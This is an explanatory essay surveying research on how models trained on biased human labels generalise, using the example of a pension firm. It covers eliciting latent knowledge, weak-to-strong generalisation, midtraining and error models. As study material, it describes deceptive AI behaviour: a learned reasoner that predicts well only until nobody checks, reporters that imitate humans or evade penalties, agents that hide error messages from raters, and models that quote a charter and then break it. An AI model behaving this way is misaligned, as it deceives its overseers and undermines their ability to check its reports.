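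Test cases can differ greatly from the training cases and still not show what a model has learned. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 such changes for reward models. A model trained to judge answers about Python programming also did well on questions about American history. It could have learned to recognise whether an answer follows the instruction, or to favour text that resembles what people write on the internet. To tell which, the researchers wrote examples where the two explanations predict different judgements. A simplified one asks for an animal that barks and forbids an answer in capitals, even though such an answer would earn $100. The models often failed on examples of this type.

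The history questions couldn't reveal this because both explanations predicted the same answers to them. For the same reason, the firm would learn little by testing its model on letters about mortgages if tone and quality rarely conflicted in them. Clymer and colleagues compare their tests to trying out aircraft parts in a wind tunnel before a flight. But engineers can use a theory of airflow to apply wind-tunnel measurements to a full-sized aircraft, and nobody has a comparable theory of how networks generalise. Passing many tests of this kind makes a model more likely to succeed on the real cases, but nobody can say by how much.

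### Errors planted on purpose

In the stand-in that most directly concerns mistaken labels, researchers introduce the mistakes deliberately, as Krestnikov did with his false rules of arithmetic. Because they know both the correct answer and the error for every case, they can test the model wherever the two differ and compute all four rows of the firm's table, including those the firm can't compute.

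Ziegler and colleagues built something close to this for judgements of style. They replaced the human labeller with a program that scored how positive each text was and always chose the one with the highest score. They could then use the same score to check how well a system trained on the program's choices did. Their artificial labeller made no mistakes, but adding a bonus for confident texts would give it the same flaw as the pension labeller. Researchers could then vary the size of the bonus, the number of labels or the size of the network, and see when the trained model learned the bonus.

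An experiment like this can show that planting a particular error in the labels, at a particular rate, causes a particular network to imitate it. It does not show whether real mistakes would have the same effect. People's mistakes are probably messier than any rule a researcher would write down, which should make them harder to learn. But a language model was trained on a lot of text by and about people who trust confident speakers, so it may need very few labels to pick up that bias, and many more to pick up an artificial rule such as favouring letters with an even number of words.

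## What prior a neural network brings

When the labels fit both models equally well, the network's prior determines which one training finds. Even if the labels favour the imitative model, as the firm's 10,000 do, a strong enough prior for the other model could still outweigh them. To judge which model the prior favours, and how strongly, we have to look at how developers build and train the network.

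### Where the prior comes from

Part of the prior comes from the architecture, which determines what a network can compute. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) compares two small networks on artificial data modelled on images. One only adds up evidence from each part of the image, and on some images no setting of its parameters does better than chance. The other has an extra layer, and at least one setting of its parameters classifies every image correctly.

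The training procedure also favours some solutions over others. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* treats ordinary training as a search for a good fit with a penalty for moving away from the network's initial weights, so those weights act as a prior.

Suppose the firm trains only on the 750 pairs in which the surer letter is also the better one. A simple model scores each pair as *u* times the difference in quality plus *v* times the difference in confidence. If both differences are 1 in every pair, and training pushes the score towards 1, any weights with *u* + *v* = 1 fit perfectly. Each training step changes *u* and *v* by the same amount, because the two differences are always equal. The starting weights therefore determine how the trained model scores pairs in which the surer letter is worse.

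| *u* and *v* before training | *u* and *v* after training | Choice when the surer letter is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Tie |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | Better letter |
| 0 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.9 | Surer letter |

Developers can add a *regulariser*, a penalty that discourages some solutions whatever the data. A common one, weight decay, shrinks all the network's numbers towards zero, which is like assuming in advance that they are probably small. In the example, long training with weight decay would bring all three models close to 0.5 and 0.5, so it would gradually remove the effect of a good starting point as well as a bad one. Stopping training early instead keeps the model near its starting point.

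A language model's starting point comes from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text before it sees any of the firm's labels. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *alignment prior* for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when prompted to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. The paper notes that pretraining usually takes most of the computing and data, and cites evidence that models resist later training and drift back towards what they learned in pretraining.

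### Optimism and pessimism about generalisation

Many machine-learning researchers expect the prior to help. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that a large fraction of the optimists he has talked to over seven years expect to find a way to get capable models to report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the training objective. He adds that many alignment researchers are very sceptical of the whole project.

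One argument for optimism is that pretraining already teaches the relevant distinctions. In *Frequent arguments about alignment*, a dialogue by a cofounder of OpenAI, a sceptic about alignment research argues that powerful models will learn the difference between the truth and common misconceptions, and between human smiles and human wellbeing. The labels would then only have to identify a distinction the network has already learned. For example, a network trained on thousands of warnings about smooth-talking salesmen has presumably learned some concept of good financial advice that doesn't depend on tone.

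The other argument is that if training tends to find simple solutions, it seems more likely to produce a direct translator than a human simulator. A translator only has to specify how each human concept corresponds to something in the AI's model of the world, while a simulator has to contain the person's whole way of thinking, including how those concepts relate to one another.

The dialogue's other speaker replies that a network may separate truth from misconception and still repeat the misconception, because pretraining rewarded the network for imitating authors who believed it. Simplicity may also favour predicting what people would say over answering honestly. As in Christiano's calculation in bits, a network that already predicts people can reuse that machinery, while an honest one needs a way to translate its model of the world into human terms. *Answering questions honestly given world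 model mismatches* discusses this translation, which is needed because an AI may divide up the world differently from a person.

This is probably a minor obstacle for pension letters, since a language model learned about risk, tax and security from human writing. It would matter more for patterns that a network found in data and that nobody has named.

The same post describes an answerer between the two models. It reasons perfectly from what a person could observe, but only in terms of the person's own concepts. It would correct the labeller's bias toward a confident tone, but it would miss a danger in a new fund if the labeller had no concept for that danger, even if the network had detected it. A summary in the comments on Christiano's post gives the example of a robot hand that only looked as if it was grasping an object.

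Much of this argument concerns facts, and it changes when the question is about preferences. A commenter on Christiano's post about honest answers notes that nobody can predict the answer to "Is this good art?" without knowing about the person answering. Similarly, the reflective model of the pension labeller has to represent how that person weighs security against growth, so it can't be much simpler than the imitative model. The two differ mainly by the bonus *b*, which takes far fewer bits to describe than the imitative model saves on the mistaken labels. A general preference for simplicity is therefore too weak to give the firm the reflective model. A starting point that already gives tone little weight might help more.

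### How a broad prior can end up relying on a reasoner

Christiano has another argument for pessimism, which applies even if every label is correct. It starts from a *universal* prior, one that gives some weight to every pattern a computer could generate. For any other computable prior Q, a universal prior P satisfies

P(x) > c × Q(x)

for all data x, where c is a fixed number above zero. In bits, P never needs more than log₂(1/c) extra to encode the data. With enough data this fixed cost stops mattering, and any two universal priors reach the same conclusions. With limited data it can decide which explanation wins. Christiano treats large neural networks as similar, since they can also represent a very wide range of patterns.

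An explanation can enter such a prior directly or through a program that itself acts as a prior. In a clumsy programming language that requires every character to appear ten times in a row, an explanation that takes 5,000 characters in a sensible language would take 50,000. But if someone can write an interpreter for the sensible language in 3,000 clumsy characters, the indirect explanation takes only 8,000 characters, 3,000 for the interpreter and 5,000 for the explanation in the sensible language.

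A reasoner can serve as the interpreter. Even before seeing any data, an intelligent agent could guess how the world works better than by drawing programs at random. For example, it could ignore hypotheses that don't explain its own existence or that make its actions irrelevant. If describing such an agent takes fewer bits than its better guesses save, the broad prior will give more weight to "whatever this agent would predict" than to a direct description of the world.

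The reasoner would be trying to produce good predictions, and its answers would look right wherever people can check them. Christiano has two worries about the cases people can't check. The reasoner's notion of a good prediction may not extend to the questions people most want answered. Or it may be pursuing an unrelated goal and predicting well only because that serves the goal for now, in which case it could do something catastrophic once nobody can check.

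He is unsure how serious this is in practice but sees a reasonable chance that it will cause trouble. The argument leaves open how much data or how large a network it would take. The firm's labels carry at most 10,000 bits, which seems too little for a network to build a reasoner from scratch. But pretraining involves vastly more data, and a language model already has some ability to work out what a given reader would approve of. "Work out which letter this labeller would mark, and mark it" is a short instruction for such a network. A network that follows it gives good answers on familiar letters, and on letters about new funds it gives whatever the labeller would have approved.

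Christiano's preferred solution is to give the original system a prior so good that no learned reasoner can predict better. Otherwise, he argues, developers will always have to work to keep training from favoring the learned reasoner.

### Penalties that might favour honest answers

A more modest remedy is to keep the network and penalise solutions the developers don't want. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would make training prefer the direct translator to the human simulator when both fit the labels. They treat the search as a game in which one side proposes a method and the other describes a possible world where it fails. That world only has to be possible, so their counterexamples don't show that a penalty would fail with ordinary networks.

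Penalising complexity, for example by stopping early or using weight decay, should count against the simulator because it contains an entire model of a person. However, the length of that model doesn't depend on the AI, while the translation gets longer the more the AI's representation of the world differs from ours. If the AI represents the world as atoms or fields, a rule for counting the people in a room could be longer than a description of the person who counts them. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't realistic.

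Penalising computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to work through a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while the translator may be able to look up what the AI has already worked out. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy for a person to reason about, because then simulating the person takes little time too. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a cleverly chosen set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

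"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses penalising an answer for depending on things the AI computes late. In the vault example, the AI predicts that the thief takes the diamond before it predicts what the camera will show, so the penalty is larger for the simulator, which needs the picture. This can fail if a careful thief rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever tell. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though whether it is safe is not yet settled. A reporter that answers "safe" once either the diamond is safe or people are bound to think so can then answer before the honest one.

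Developers could also penalise reporters that work with many different AIs. A translator is like a dictionary for one particular AI, while a simulator needs only the video and so works with almost any AI. A simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected AI and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. This check adds little complexity if that AI is simple to describe.

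The last proposal is to compare the reporter's answers across cases. If two scenes are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person would notice it, something is wrong. A dishonest reporter could learn to give consistent stories, but the authors call their argument that it could "very far from watertight". In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

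The firm could try its own consistency check by rewriting each letter in a different tone with the same content. The imitative model would change its ranking of some close pairs, and a penalty on such changes would push training towards the reflective model. This helps only if the firm is right that tone shouldn't matter. The penalty also has to outweigh the imitative model's advantage in fitting the mistaken labels, whereas in the vault example it only has to break a tie.

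Hiding information about people from the network would keep it from learning to predict them, which would remove some of the reasons for pessimism. Christiano examined this idea in a later post and concluded that it seems hard to carry out, according to the summary under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. When the goal is to learn preferences, hiding information about people would also remove information that the reflective model needs.

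Christiano's scheme gives a model two outputs, one that answers honestly and one that predicts what a human would say. Instead of penalising human prediction, it tries to reduce the bits needed to specify honesty by requiring the two outputs to agree. This can't save more bits than the honest output takes to specify, because training could always make the outputs agree by copying one into the other. It saves even fewer if simulated worlds with people in them produce correct language more readily than simple programs do, because the agreement is then less surprising.

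The scheme also needs labels with no errors that the model can identify. If a person miscounts chairs because one is hidden, and the model can't detect the hidden chair either, the mistake does no harm. The firm's labels don't meet this requirement, since any capable language model can detect a confident tone. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up by someone who worked on the scheme with Christiano, identifies many problems with it and ways to fix some of them.

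### When a student fails to copy its teacher's errors

Even without a special training scheme, networks sometimes become more accurate than the labels they learn from. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a stronger model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker supervisor (the teacher) and becomes more accurate than the teacher. Researchers have observed this in language models, and several theories explain when it should happen.

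The most direct explanation is that the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes. Oh and colleagues credit Lang and colleagues (2024) with a framework based on this idea, and Charikar and colleagues (2024) with relating the student's gain to its *misfit*, how far it remains from the teacher's labels after training. Suppose the pension labeller scores letters and adds 10 points for a confident tone. When one letter in a pair sounds more confident, the labeller's score for the pair is off by 10, a squared error of 100. A student that can judge quality but can't detect tone has a squared misfit of 100 and no error. If it can add at most 5 points for tone, its squared misfit and squared error are both 25. If it can add the full 10, it fits the labels perfectly and has the same squared error as the labeller, 100.

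The guarantee behind this arithmetic requires that the student can represent the truth and that its possible solutions form a *convex* set, meaning that a blend of any two is also a possible solution. Large networks generally don't meet the second condition.

Other theories rely on stopping training early. In the data that Oh and colleagues study, some images contain an easy clue to the right answer, some a hard clue and some both. The teacher can't use the hard clue, so its labels are guesses on images that contain only that clue. Its labels are mostly right on images with both clues, and the student learns from these images to use the hard clue too. The student can then correct the teacher's guesses. The proof assumes that plenty of images contain both clues. In experiments, the student's accuracy fell back to roughly the teacher's when training continued until the student fitted every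 label.

The student may also have a stronger regulariser than the teacher, or represent the data in a way that shares few of the teacher's errors. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) find that the student can outperform the teacher without any such advantage. Their teacher and student are linear models of the same kind, and both train until they fit their data exactly. With an intermediate number of labels, the student can keep more of what the teacher got right than of what it got wrong. With too few, it learns too little. With too many, it becomes an exact copy of the teacher, since 500 varied cases are enough to determine every number in a model with 500 adjustable numbers. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 experiment on language models in which too many of the teacher's labels likewise removed the student's gain, even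 when the student was much more capable than the teacher.

In each of these theories, something stops the student from copying the teacher's mistakes, such as too little capacity, time or data, or a penalty. None of them shows that a student without such limits would avoid the mistakes. The theories also deal with mistakes that are easier to avoid learning. Zeinalpour and Najafi's teacher errs because of random noise in its own training data, and Oh and colleagues' teacher in effect guesses at random on the hard images. The pension labeller, by contrast, makes the same mistake whenever a confident letter is only slightly worse.

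The firm could deliberately limit how much its student learns, but that removes whatever the student would have learned last, which isn't necessarily the mistake. A confident tone is probably easier to detect than a wrong tax rule, so a student that stopped early might learn to reward tone before it learned much about quality. Better students are more able to fit the labeller's mistakes, which makes this problem worse. They may also help, because a well-pretrained student may already judge quality well and need to change only a little to fit most of the labels. A 2026 analysis that Zeinalpour and Najafi cite finds that a shared pretrained starting point can by itself produce weak-to-strong generalisation, though in a very simple model.

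### Shaping the prior with added documents

Developers could try to choose the model's starting point through *alignment midtraining*, a stage after most of pretraining in which the model reads documents about how an AI should behave, before it learns from examples of the task. *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment* describes this as a stage where developers can intervene with comparatively few resources.

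Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. They then tested the models on invented scenarios that offered a good and a bad action. The model trained without added stories chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding stories of well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, cut this to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no stories, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After both models were trained further as assistants and prompted to behave well, the rates were 34% without the stories and 9% with them. Most of the benefit remained when the stories were added only in the last tenth of the training.

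*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the firm's problem. They trained two models on identical examples, after first training each on text about a different description of intended behaviour. The models adopted different values, and because the examples were the same, the difference came from the prior each model had beforehand.

But the effect may not generalize far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a larger, production-style model on documents from Tice and colleagues, then trained it to reason. The documents still made some difference on questions like those in the original study. On more realistic conversations and tasks, models trained on documents about good AIs mostly behaved like models trained on documents about bad ones. OpenAI tested only one kind of document and left out safety training, and it remains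 hopeful about other kinds.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for mistaken labels. Its models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. The researchers first trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the profit-maximising option 92% of the time.

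The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After that, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In a version with 10% of the examples favouring each motive, both motives still weakened. The pension labeller's mistakes make up 3% of the labels, so documents about ignoring tone might not help the firm much. The comparison isn't exact, because the firm also has 450 labels in which the person resisted a confident letter.

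The charter model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often with the 2% of conflicting examples as without them, so asking it about its values wouldn't have revealed the change.

Midtraining also helped less with rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The examples left out two of the charter's seven clauses, and the documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone following them. That is discouraging for letters about new funds, where nobody can yet show the model a good judgement.

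These results come mostly from single training runs in one artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods. They also found that the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% when a model later learned the ambiguous task from examples, but by only 8% when it learned by reinforcement without written reasoning. Models that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

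## Stating in advance how people err

The firm can't easily tell whether a network's prior will steer it away from the labeller's weakness for a confident tone. The firm could instead write down how it thinks the labeller errs, and use this *error model* to infer from each label what the labeller would judge on reflection. With the right error model, the firm could learn from mistaken labels without learning the mistakes, but it can't tell from the labels whether the error model is right.

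### Working backwards from a label

The calculation needs assumptions about both how likely each reflective judgement is before the label comes in and how likely each label is given that judgement.

Take a pair in which one letter sounds surer, and suppose the firm knows nothing else about it. In the labelled set, the surer letter is better half the time. The labeller always picks it when it is better, and picks it 40% of the time when it is worse. If the labeller picks the surer letter, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is better as

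(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 71%.

If the labeller picks the other letter, that letter is certainly better, because this labeller never makes the opposite mistake. A firm that assumed a 3% chance of error in either direction would be 97% sure that the labeller had picked the better letter in both cases, and so would put far too much trust in the labeller's preference for surer letters.

Since 71% is more than half, the firm would still send the letter the labeller picked. On the target letters, though, the surer letter might be better in only one pair out of five. If the labeller picks it half the time when it is worse, the same calculation gives 33%, so the firm should send the letter the labeller rejected. To find the mistakes among ordinary letters, the firm needs a more detailed error model that includes the bonus *b*. It could then fit the labels with *q* plus *b* and rank letters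 by *q* alone.

Most researchers use one formula for every kind of mistake. It gives the chance that a person picks option A over option B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(q_A − q_B))),

where q_A and q_B are the values of the options to that person, and β is how reliably they pick the better one. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β is 1, they pick a letter that is better by one point 73% of the time, and a letter that is better by three points 95% of the time. This is the Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF, with β written out. Researchers also call it *noisy rationality* or *Boltzmann rationality*.

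The formula allows for more mistakes on close pairs, but not for mistakes that consistently go in one direction. It implies that people pick the better option more often than not, whatever the options are. The labeller would pick the worse letter every time in the 300 pairs where tone misled them, so a firm that fitted the formula to those labels would conclude that the worse letter was better. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. People usually underestimate how long work will take, so the student probably wanted to finish sooner. The formula doesn't include that tendency, so it would fit equally well if the student had overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

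### Error rates that fit the same labels

The 71% depended on knowing that the labeller picks the surer letter 40% of the time when it is worse. The labels show only that the labeller picked it in 1,050 of the 1,500 pairs where one letter sounded surer, or 70%. If *s* is the share of these pairs in which the surer letter is better, and *e* is the error rate when it is worse, then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *e* = 0.7.

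Many combinations of *s* and *e* satisfy this equation.

| Surer letter is better | Labeller picks it when it is worse | Mistakes in 1,500 pairs | Chance that it is better, once picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 300 | 71% |
| 10% | 67% | 900 | 14% |
| 70% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

The last row describes a labeller who makes no mistakes. With more labels, the firm could measure the 70% more exactly, but that wouldn't help it choose a row. The firm could sort the pairs more finely, for example by subject or length, but each new group would have its own *s* and *e*. This is a simple example of the general result that preferences can't be separated from mistakes using choices alone.

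### Inferring biases together with preferences

Researchers have tried to improve on noisy rationality in two main ways, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They add detail to the error model by hand, or they learn it from data. (*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring what someone wants from what they do.)

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added detail by hand to the model of how people err. Its simulated people walk around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. They may wrongly believe that a restaurant is open, and they may discount the future *hyperbolically*, which means dividing the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. If *k* = 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so they prefer $100 now. But they slightly prefer $110 in 31 days to $100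 in 30 days. Such a person makes plans and then abandons them, for example by setting out for a vegetarian café but going into a doughnut shop on the way.

The program infers a person's preferences, beliefs and discounting together from their route. In one test, a person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, because the routes looked like those of someone struggling with temptation. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

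The researchers checked the program against human judgement. When 120 people rated explanations of similar routes, temptation scored highest. Another 50 people saw the three meals, and 54% thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. These tests show that the program reasons somewhat as onlookers do, but not that it finds what a real person would endorse on reflection. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than onlookers' guesses is a priority.

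The program could recognise temptation because its designers had included it among the possible explanations. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid listing biases in advance by having a neural network learn how a person plans. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to either tell the system what the person wants in some tasks or assume that the person is close to rational. They built in the assumption of near-rationality by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner.

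They tested both versions on simulated people with various biases in a simple navigation task. The table shows how much of the available reward a system obtained by acting on the wants it had inferred, averaged over all the simulated people.

| How the system models the person | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learns the planning, knowing what the person wants in some tasks | 90% |
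| Learns the planning, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learns the planning with neither aid | 3% |

The version in the last row predicted people's actions best. When the person planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of their moves on new maps, while the version that started from a perfect planner predicted 64%. A developer who picked the more accurate predictor of the two would have picked the one whose inferences about what people wanted were nearly worthless.

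Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the neural network planned only approximately. When the simulated people were biased but not noisy, an exact planner that did not model their biases obtained 88% to 99% of the reward, while the two successful learning methods obtained 81% to 92%. With some noisy simulated people, however, the exact planner obtained only about 9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need to combine learning with what is already known about human biases.

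Assuming that people are nearly rational wouldn't help the pension firm. One explanation of the labels is that the labeller wants confident letters for their own sake. The labeller is perfectly rational under that explanation, so a system that started by assuming perfect rationality would have no reason to reject it. Knowing what the person wants in some tasks would help more. The firm would need reflective labels for some pairs and would have to assume that the labeller errs in the same way on the rest. Shah and colleagues call this assumption of a constant bias strong, since people probably have different biases for different tasks.

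### When uncertainty reveals what someone wants

In some cases, researchers can also prove that a person's choices reveal their preferences, even if the person reasons badly. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. A doctor who thinks a missed heart attack is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment should treat whenever the chance of a heart attack is at least 20%. An observer who knows each patient's chance can work out how the doctor weighs the two mistakes by finding the chance at which the doctor starts treating. If the patients' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 74 decisions are enough to locate that threshold to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If every case is obvious, any sensible doctor makes the same decisions, so the observer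 can't learn how this doctor weighs the mistakes, however many decisions they see.

The method still works if the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, provided the observer knows this. The observer then works out the chance of a heart attack given those two measurements alone. If the observer doesn't know which data the doctor ignores, the observer can still find the weighing under a further technical condition, but needs many more decisions to do so. The observer has to know what form the mistakes take, because assuming only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as possible isn't enough, even with unlimited data.

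Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the observer knows how often patients with given symptoms really have heart attacks, so the observer can tell how much weight each symptom deserves and whether the doctor overrates any of them. The firm could do the same for factual claims in the letters. If it later found out which figures were correct, it could measure how well a confident tone predicts correct figures and compare that with the weight the labeller gives to tone. But it can't do this for the question of which letter is better, because the right answer there is the reflective judgement, which the firm doesn't have.

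### Raters with missing or false information

Some mistakes come from what raters can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads only its log. The agent can hide error messages, so a rater who sees no error has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater is too trusting, standard RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors. If the rater is too suspicious, it may teach the agent to fill the log with unnecessary detail to show that it did the work.

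Lang and colleagues put the labeller's beliefs into the noisy-choice formula. The labeller compares the average values of everything that might have happened, given what they saw, rather than the values of what actually happened. Even if the developer knows these beliefs exactly and has unlimited labels, the labels may not determine the values. In the pension example, suppose the labeller reads each letter without seeing the client's file and thinks it is equally likely to be meant for either of two kinds of client. A letter worth 10 to the first kind and 0 to the second has an average value of 5, and so does one worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second. The labeller would treat the two letters alike, so the firm couldn't learn which clients should receive which letter.

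Other comparisons sometimes determine the missing values, which removes the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues tested four simulated cases in which standard RLHF led to the wrong behaviour. Accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the right behaviour in three of them, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that where no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. They add that beliefs can vary from rater to rater, and that nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complicated situation.

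Raters can also be wrong about the AI system they are helping to train. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, but a clumsy car trained on that preference may drive off the cliff. In simulations, an agent that never moved at random scored 7.9 when the rater knew this and 1.7 when the rater thought it did so 30% of the time. Accurate beliefs weren't always best, though, since an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better with a rater who thought it never did.

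They then tested real people. One group watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. All of them compared the same pairs of driving clips. Each group had 46 people after exclusions for inattention. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and the third group didn't differ significantly from either. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the study shows that a belief about the system can shift labels in one direction, which the usual formula doesn't allow for. The researchers recommend correcting the belief by telling raters what the system can and can't do, which may be easier than modelling the belief's effects.

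### What a slightly wrong error model can do

In a post on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans warn that a system with the wrong error model can be badly wrong about what people want even when it predicts their behavior well. In one simulation, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a system that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to her not caring about finishing. When she does finish, its estimate returns to roughly where it began, because it now attributes her behavior on all nine days to noise. A system that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

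Their second example has someone do boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A system that correctly models the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors in its model of how the person plans would bring it below 99%. The firm would have the same problem if it estimated *b* slightly wrongly. Its model would mispredict some labels, and an imitative model that mispredicted none would look better.

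One could object that the system that understands the goal should do better eventually, because it also predicts how the person does the work. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable, but point out that language researchers once made a similar prediction and were wrong. Those researchers expected models built around grammar to predict text better than models that only tracked which words tend to follow which.

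A further example suggests that even perfect predictions of a person's behaviour in every situation might not be enough to reveal what the person values. Bob is a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment were certain to help him stop. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour across many imagined situations. People who doubt this theory rely on what they know about addiction, which is hard to state as a formal assumption.

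Computer scientists have since studied how much a small mistake in the error model can distort the inferred values. The distortion can be large. Suppose the labeller follows the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, except that they also press the wrong button 1% of the time, and the firm overlooks this. However bad a letter is, the labeller will reject it at most 99% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 points under the formula. The firm will therefore infer that a letter 20 points worse than the alternative is only about 4.6 points worse. Consider a new writing style that improves nine letters out of ten by 1 point and makes the tenth 20 points worse. It lowers quality by 1.1 points on average, but the firm would infer an average gain of about 0.4 points, so its system would adopt the style.

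Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. For any set of observed choices among a continuous range of actions, they can construct a person who differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes and whose inferred values are nevertheless badly wrong. But this person's quirks fall on exactly the actions that were observed, which is unlikely in practice. The optimistic result says that

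average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/*c*) × error in the model of the person.

It requires the person's choices to respond smoothly to their values, and *c* measures how strongly they do. Roughly, if raising one value makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. If this holds, improving the error model reduces the largest possible error in the inferred values. In several simulated tasks, and with data from people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the inferred values.

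Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one set of values fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often the smoothness condition holds. They also reject the measure of error, because two sets of values can be very close numerically but rank letters in opposite orders. For example, one set might give two letters 0.001 and −0.001, while the other gives them −0.001 and 0.001. When Skalse and Abate instead measure error by how the inferred values rank possible ways of acting, they find that very mild mistakes in the error model can lead to very large errors.

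The two papers are compatible, since one describes what can happen and the other describes what happened in a few simple tasks. The pessimistic one is probably the better guide for the pension firm. The bound from Hong and colleagues applies to errors in situations like those in the data, and they accept that no such bound can cover a system's performance in an unknown new setting. An error model that is only slightly wrong about the labelled letters may therefore be very wrong about the target letters.

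### Finding an error model outside the labels

Psychology is one source of error models. The firm can use it to learn which mistakes to look for and in which direction they go, as with the student who underestimates the work. Psychology is less likely to provide the size of the bonus for this labeller and these letters. Hong and colleagues note that accurate models of human behaviour remain an open problem after decades of research in psychology, neuroscience and economics.

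The firm could measure the bonus itself with an experiment like the one by Dandekar and colleagues, which changed people's beliefs while keeping the clips the same. It could give the labeller pairs of letters with known differences in content and change only the tone of one letter. This would show how much tone affects the labeller's choices, but not that the effect is a mistake.

To check which row of the table of error rates is right, the firm can ask the labeller to reconsider 100 pairs, picked at random from those in which the labeller chose the surer letter, and collect reflective labels for them. If the first row is right, the labeller will stand by 71 of these choices, give or take 9. The number would be about 14 if the second row is right and 100 if the third is, so the firm could easily tell the three apart. At Ought's figure, the sample would take 500 hours, but the firm would learn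 how far to trust more than a thousand quick labels.

Some labellers may make fewer mistakes with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act on them. They prove that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the person improves, and that no guarantee is possible in other cases. This approach would help the firm only if the labeller's bias towards a confident tone faded over time, and a labeller who never hears what happened to the clients has little reason to change.

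An error rate measured on ordinary letters doesn't apply to the target letters. When the labeller picked the surer letter, the firm would believe it was better 71% of the time, but the true figure for the target letters might be 33%. An estimate of *b* would apply better, because it describes the cause of the mistakes, but the bonus may grow with the tone. The firm has no corrections to learn from for the new kind of fund, because the labeller can't assess it even after a day with the documents. The firm would have to assume the labeller errs there in the same way as elsewhere.

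## Using human judgement as the prior

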